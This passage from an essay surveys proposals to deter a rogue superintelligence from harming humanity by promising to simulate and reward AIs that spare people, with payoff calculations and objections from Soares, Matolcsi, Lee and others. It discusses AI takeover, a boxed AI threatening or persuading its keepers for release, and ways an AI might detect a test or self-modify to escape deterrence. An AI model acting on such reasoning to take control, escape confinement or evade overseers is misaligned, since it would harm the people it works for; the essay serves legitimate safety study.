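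The real rogue AI has read the whole internet, so it knows about the promise. Because it cannot tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050, it may spare people who have no power over it.

Nelson saw the resemblance to Dr. Evil's problem. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he guessed that Elga, who thinks Dr. Evil should surrender, would not surrender in that position. Elsewhere on the blog, Nelson admitted that no human would accept such an argument, but thought an AI might.

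He also proposed an "open promise", which leaves the details to the superintelligence. Once it exists, people would ask it which promise they should have made, and keep that one. Keeping the promise could use no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources. The promise must also have been worth making, for example because it lowered the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to below 49.9995%.

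### What the AI has to want

The less the AI gives up by sparing people, the less likely it has to think it is that it is simulated. Nelson worked this out for a simplified version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it takes over the world with no regard for the inhabitants, and 0.999 if it takes over but mostly leaves them alone. If it is simulated and harms them, it gets nothing. With p as the probability that it is simulated, it does better to leave them alone when

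0.999 > 1 − p,

so p has to be only slightly more than one in a thousand.

An agent of this kind considers longer explanations of its experience less probable, with each extra bit of description halving the probability. "I am the first powerful AI ever built" may be slightly shorter than "I am the second, and the first one is simulating my surroundings." But the second explanation can be about ten bits longer, which makes it about a thousand times less probable (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and still be probable enough to make the agent behave.

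But this agent also expects no reward in any world too complicated for it to compute. If the agent can't understand the friendly superintelligence, it dismisses the possibility of being simulated and does as it likes. Nelson still listed this problem five years later in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). He added that humans never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and that the reasons for this might apply to many or even all other powerful minds.

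Whether the prospect of being simulated deters an AI also depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to finish a calculation, a simulated AI can achieve it as well as a real one. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may not count simulated ones. It would then reason that if it is simulated, nothing it does will affect the number of paperclips, so it may as well act as though it is real. Nelson noted that other goals could refer explicitly to the world outside any simulation.

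One LessWrong reader objected that nobody could promise to simulate every possible rogue AI, because even those that want to finish a calculation could be working on endless different calculations. Another answered that the simulators could draw rogue AIs at random from the kinds that people might have built. A kind that is a million times rarer than another would then be a million times rarer both in the simulations and in the futures where a rogue AI really takes over. AIs of both kinds would therefore have the same reason to suspect that they are simulated, provided the simulators have a fairly accurate idea of which AIs people would have built.

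### Do simulated payoffs count?

A LessWrong discussion of Nelson's proposal includes a small example of the choice such an agent faces. She thinks she is equally likely to be real or to be a simulation that someone created only to make the real agent choose C.

| | If she is real | If she is simulated | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (do what the simulator wants) | −10 | +10 | ½ × (−10) + ½ × 10 = 0 |
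| D (ignore the simulator) | +50 | −100 | ½ × 50 + ½ × (−100) = −25 |

She should choose C. But if she gives payoffs inside a simulation only a thousandth of the weight of real ones, C is worth ½ × (−10 + 0.01), or about −5, and D is worth ½ × (50 − 0.1), or about 25, so she should choose D. She should choose D whenever she gives simulated payoffs less than about 55% of the weight of real ones.

The example was meant to restate the view of a reader who thought that only the underlying physical world matters. On this view, whoever controls the computer can rewrite everything in the simulation, so winning inside it doesn't make up for losing outside, just as a pleasant daydream doesn't help someone who is starving. This reader would tell a simulator to go ahead with the torture, and expected any accurate copy to put up with some pain so that the original could win.

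The reader meant roughly that the discount on a simulated payoff should depend on the kind of payoff. Pleasure is as good in a simulation as outside one, but an accomplishment, such as gaining power, may be worth nothing if somebody can undo it at will. Torture also hurts just as much in a simulation, so a selfish Dave is easier to frighten than most machines, whose goals may concern only the outside world.

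Nelson's AI is an exception, as another participant pointed out. If a simulated AI finishes its calculation, a physical computer somewhere has done that calculation. Both the original and the copy want it done, so the risk of being switched off threatens a goal they share. The first reader replied that this depends on what the AI means by finishing. It might want the digits stored in a particular physical object, and then a simulated result would not satisfy it. The reply is fair, but it only narrows the range of AIs that the proposal could influence.

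An AI might also protect itself by removing its own ability to understand such promises before it looks at the outside world. Whether this helps depends on what the simulators do with AIs that have changed themselves in this way. Suppose they switch them off. Let G be the probability that the AI finishes its calculation if it leaves the Earth alone, and B the probability if it uses the whole planet. If N is its probability of being unsimulated, the change pays only when

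B × N > G.

If B is 100% and G is 95%, the AI should change itself only if it is more than 95% sure that it is real. (If the simulators gave up on AIs that had changed themselves, the change would always pay.)

### Paying in planets

David Matolcsi's pledge, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, avoids several of these problems. He would reward simulated AIs with real planets outside the simulation, which even a paperclip maximiser should want. He also wants every AI to be better off for having been created, partly for moral reasons and partly so that other AIs don't treat the offer as a threat. An AI that harms its simulated humans would lose its chance of a reward, but the simulators might let it go on running on a server.

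To earn ten planets, a simulated AI has to take control without harming people, prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, and then change its own code so that it will leave the humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is simulated. A real AI that followed the same reasoning could later conquer the universe and become certain that it was not simulated, but by then it would be unable to harm the humans.

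Suppose a real AI loses one planet by sparing humanity and a simulated one gains ten. If the AI assigns probability p to being in one of these simulations, it should spare humanity when 10p is more than 1 − p, which is when p is above about 9%.

Matolcsi recognises that the AI may have to give up much more, because leaving Earth habitable could delay its expansion into space. He estimates that a year's delay would reduce the resources it could reach by at most a hundred-millionth. People in control of a universe could still offer more than that without giving up much.

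Some AIs might want only to survive, or to finish a limited task. Matolcsi thinks people could ask more of them. Such an AI would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor that served human interests. If it merely spared people, it would have a 50% chance of surviving, and if it harmed them, 25% at most. It would gain almost nothing from owning the whole universe, so handing over power could be worthwhile for it.

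One difficulty is making the simulation convincing. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's coauthor on functional decision theory, thinks an AI would know when it had reached the real world. It could factor very large numbers to test how much computing power was available, or see whether a stock market reacted to its trades as a market full of human minds would. Matolcsi answers that a young AI cannot know what computers exist outside its world, and that simulators could interfere with its senses and even its thoughts. *Message to Any Future AI*, which takes up Nelson's idea, adds that simulations might be nested to an unknown depth, so an AI that escaped from one could still be in another.

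### Does anything depend on what the AI chooses?

Two years before Matolcsi made his pledge, Soares had argued that people were too optimistic about bargaining with AIs that follow policy-based theories. In one example, people keep a paperclip maximiser in a box and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. They study its code without fully understanding it and guess that it has a 50% chance of keeping its word. An expected quarter of the universe seems better to them than what they would get from the next AI, so they let it out.

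The AI then keeps everything. An AI that meant to cheat would have looked the same to them, and they would have released it too. Honesty therefore gains the AI nothing and loses it half of its paperclips. It has a reason to give them up only if they would have kept it in the box had it been going to cheat. For the same reason, a follower of a policy-based theory takes both boxes from a predictor who fills the opaque one for everybody.

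Matolcsi's plan passes this test. The AI has to guess whether anyone is watching, but the simulators can see what it does and reward it only if it spares the humans, so they don't have to predict its choice.

Soares also considered a plan in which the AI gives people half the universe and they use some of it to simulate and reward the AI. If they offer 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 51% by cooperating and 100% by refusing. Matolcsi accepts this point, which is why the reward in his proposal comes from worlds where people never lost control.

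There may be too few worlds in which humanity controls AI. Soares and Matolcsi both assume that every possible quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A person who gives humanity a 20% chance of controlling AI may only be expressing uncertainty about what will happen, and the outcome could still be the same in nearly every branch that starts from today. Soares calculated that if people succeed in fewer than about one branch in 2⁷⁵, the survivors could give up everything they own and still not buy one star for each branch that failed.

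Matolcsi replied that the payers could belong to any civilisation enough like ours to make the same offer, including ones that branched off 200 years ago. He also thought that if the result were as fixed as Soares suggested, there would be little point in working on AI safety. Both replies have some merit, but they weaken the idea that people are insuring themselves. Soares agreed that the odds could be much better for branches that split off decades ago, but many people there would be different people from those in our branch.

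### Does the number of simulations matter?

A LessWrong user called habryka thought the simulations were mostly a distraction, and that ordinary acausal trade did the real work. People who control their AI in some worlds pay for the lives of people who don't in others. Let h be the probability that people stay in control, and R the total number of planets they would pay an AI that spares humanity. If an AI follows a policy-based theory and sparing people costs it one planet, it should spare them when

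h × R > 1 − h.

R has to be more than 9 if h is 10%, and more than 99 if h is 1%. The number of copies doesn't appear in the calculation, so ten million planets for one simulated AI are as good as ten planets for each of a million simulated AIs.

Matolcsi accepts this for such an AI, but thinks the first AI to take over might follow CDT. It would then spare people only if it thought it might be simulated itself, because only a simulated AI can cause its own reward. More simulations could make that seem more likely, but this depends, as Dave's defence did, on how the AI reasons about its own location. Under SIA, a million simulations would make the AI almost certain it was in one, even if h were only 1%. Under SSA, its confidence would stay at about 1%, and the simulators would have to offer each copy more than 99 planets.

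Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations of its younger self, in worlds where nobody rewards kindness. It could run so many that a young AI would probably be in one of them. This would reassure an AI that considered only how likely it was to be in a human simulation. But a careful AI would leave the victorious AI's simulations out of its calculation if its choices in them had no consequences. To cancel the human offer, the victorious AI would have to reward its copies for not sparing people. Matolcsi doubts that an AI would give up more than a planet to save one.

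Soares eventually conceded part of the argument. While he and Matolcsi were settling the terms of a bet Matolcsi had proposed, Matolcsi persuaded him that rogue AIs should accept a convincing simulator's offer. Soares still thought that hiding the simulation achieved nothing. If simulators would give an AI two stars for leaving one to the humans who built it, they could instead reveal themselves, buy the humans from the AI for one star, and give the humans another. Either way, the AI and the humans each gain one star.

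If open trade works as well as deception, humanity's fate depends on which aliens want to buy people, and they might want them for purposes that people would hate. Matolcsi would still run some simulations, because without them an AI might discover that there were no aliens within reach to trade with.

### Which simulators would the AI try to please?

An AI that believes it is simulated has no particular reason to think the simulators like humans. Soares asked why the simulators wouldn't reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks the most obvious candidate for the simulator is a successful human civilisation, because it would have a strong reason to simulate the moment when people lose control of AI. The offer also specifies what the AI should do, and Matolcsi published it partly so that a future AI would read it. But a published offer is weak evidence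 about who is running a simulation.

Knight Lee's *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* tries to make the message more general. The simulators would create worlds in which some group appears to have absolute power, and afterwards reward its members if they had been kind to the weak. In one such world, the group might be a few old women who have mastered magic. Whenever they came close to concluding that magic was impossible, the simulators would edit their thoughts so that even their mathematics seemed to confirm that magic was real.

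This editing is meant to deal with an AI that can prove humans never had a chance. If h is zero, Matolcsi's worlds contain nobody to reward the AI. An AI that knew about Lee's tests could not fully trust its proof, since simulators might have altered its reasoning. Lee thinks a tiny doubt would be enough for it to use 0.0000001% of the universe for kindness. The testers would not punish unkind AIs harshly, because they might be in a test themselves.

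Matolcsi wasn't sure how an AI in such complete doubt could know what the simulators wanted, since they might be crystal people who care about rocks. Lee answered that the AI should be kind to every weaker agent, and that the universe has room for them all. Matolcsi replied that an AI that cannot trust logic cannot be confident about what counts as an agent either. His objection seems right, because the doubt that makes the AI consider kindness also removes most of its grounds for thinking that the simulators want kindness.

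In a recent LessWrong essay, a fictional AI draws an alarming conclusion from the same uncertainty. A researcher at an AI company in 2028 is questioning the AI, a superintelligence that can only exchange text with him. It argues that the most likely simulators are agents that reward others for creating agents like them, because goals that encourage their own creation should be more common than goals that don't. If he let it out, it would spend a large share of the world's resources on simulations of this kind.

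The researcher asks whether people could protect themselves by promising to simulate their own situation and reward everyone in it, which is almost exactly Dave's defence. The AI doubts that anyone would keep the promise, and adds that if the researcher is already simulated, the people outside may not be making the same choice. The company scraps the model.

The AI's claim about which goals are common is speculative, since nobody knows how often agents build others in the hope of such a reward. But Nelson's 2012 list includes the same danger, that other simulation arguments might overwhelm his own and make an AI's behaviour hard to predict. Teaching an AI to obey possible simulators could therefore make it less safe.

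### The missing predictor

Nelson's version has the predictor that Dave's promise lacked. The friendly superintelligence finds out what a rogue AI would do by running a copy of it, and rewards the copy accordingly. A predictor who simulates the person facing Newcomb's boxes does much the same. The superintelligence runs its copy ten years after the rogue AI would have made its choice, but Lewis showed that the delay need not matter.

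The rogue AI also has to predict people. It will spare them only if it expects the winners in the other future to keep their promise, and it may be very good at working out whether they would. This gives the promise a use that Dave's promise never had. If the people making the promise would break it, the AI can foresee that and has no reason to spare anyone.

Unlike Dave's promise, Nelson's could also save lives. However, the people who carry out the promise were never in danger from that rogue AI, and the people they save live in the future where the AI took over.

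Dave could similarly promise that, if he ever has a superintelligence, he will ask it to run copies of the boxed AI and reward those that don't threaten their keepers. This should be easier than simulating a whole world, because the boxed AI sees only what appears on its terminal and has no stock market to test.

A small reward could also be enough if Dave is stubborn. Suppose the AI thinks he has a one in a thousand chance of giving in, so a threat is worth a thousandth as much to it as its freedom. If the promised reward is worth a hundredth as much as freedom, and torturing copies has almost no downside for the AI, it should keep quiet once it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that it is simulated. If Dave were ten times as likely to give in, that threshold would rise to 50%.

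An AI that enjoys torture is harder to reward, since Matolcsi would not give planets to an AI that planned to commit atrocities on them. He suggests offering such AIs a substitute. For example, an AI that loved hunting foxes might get 30 planets instead of 10 if it agreed to hunt robots that feel nothing. A torturer might also accept victims that feel nothing, unless it cared whether the pain was real.
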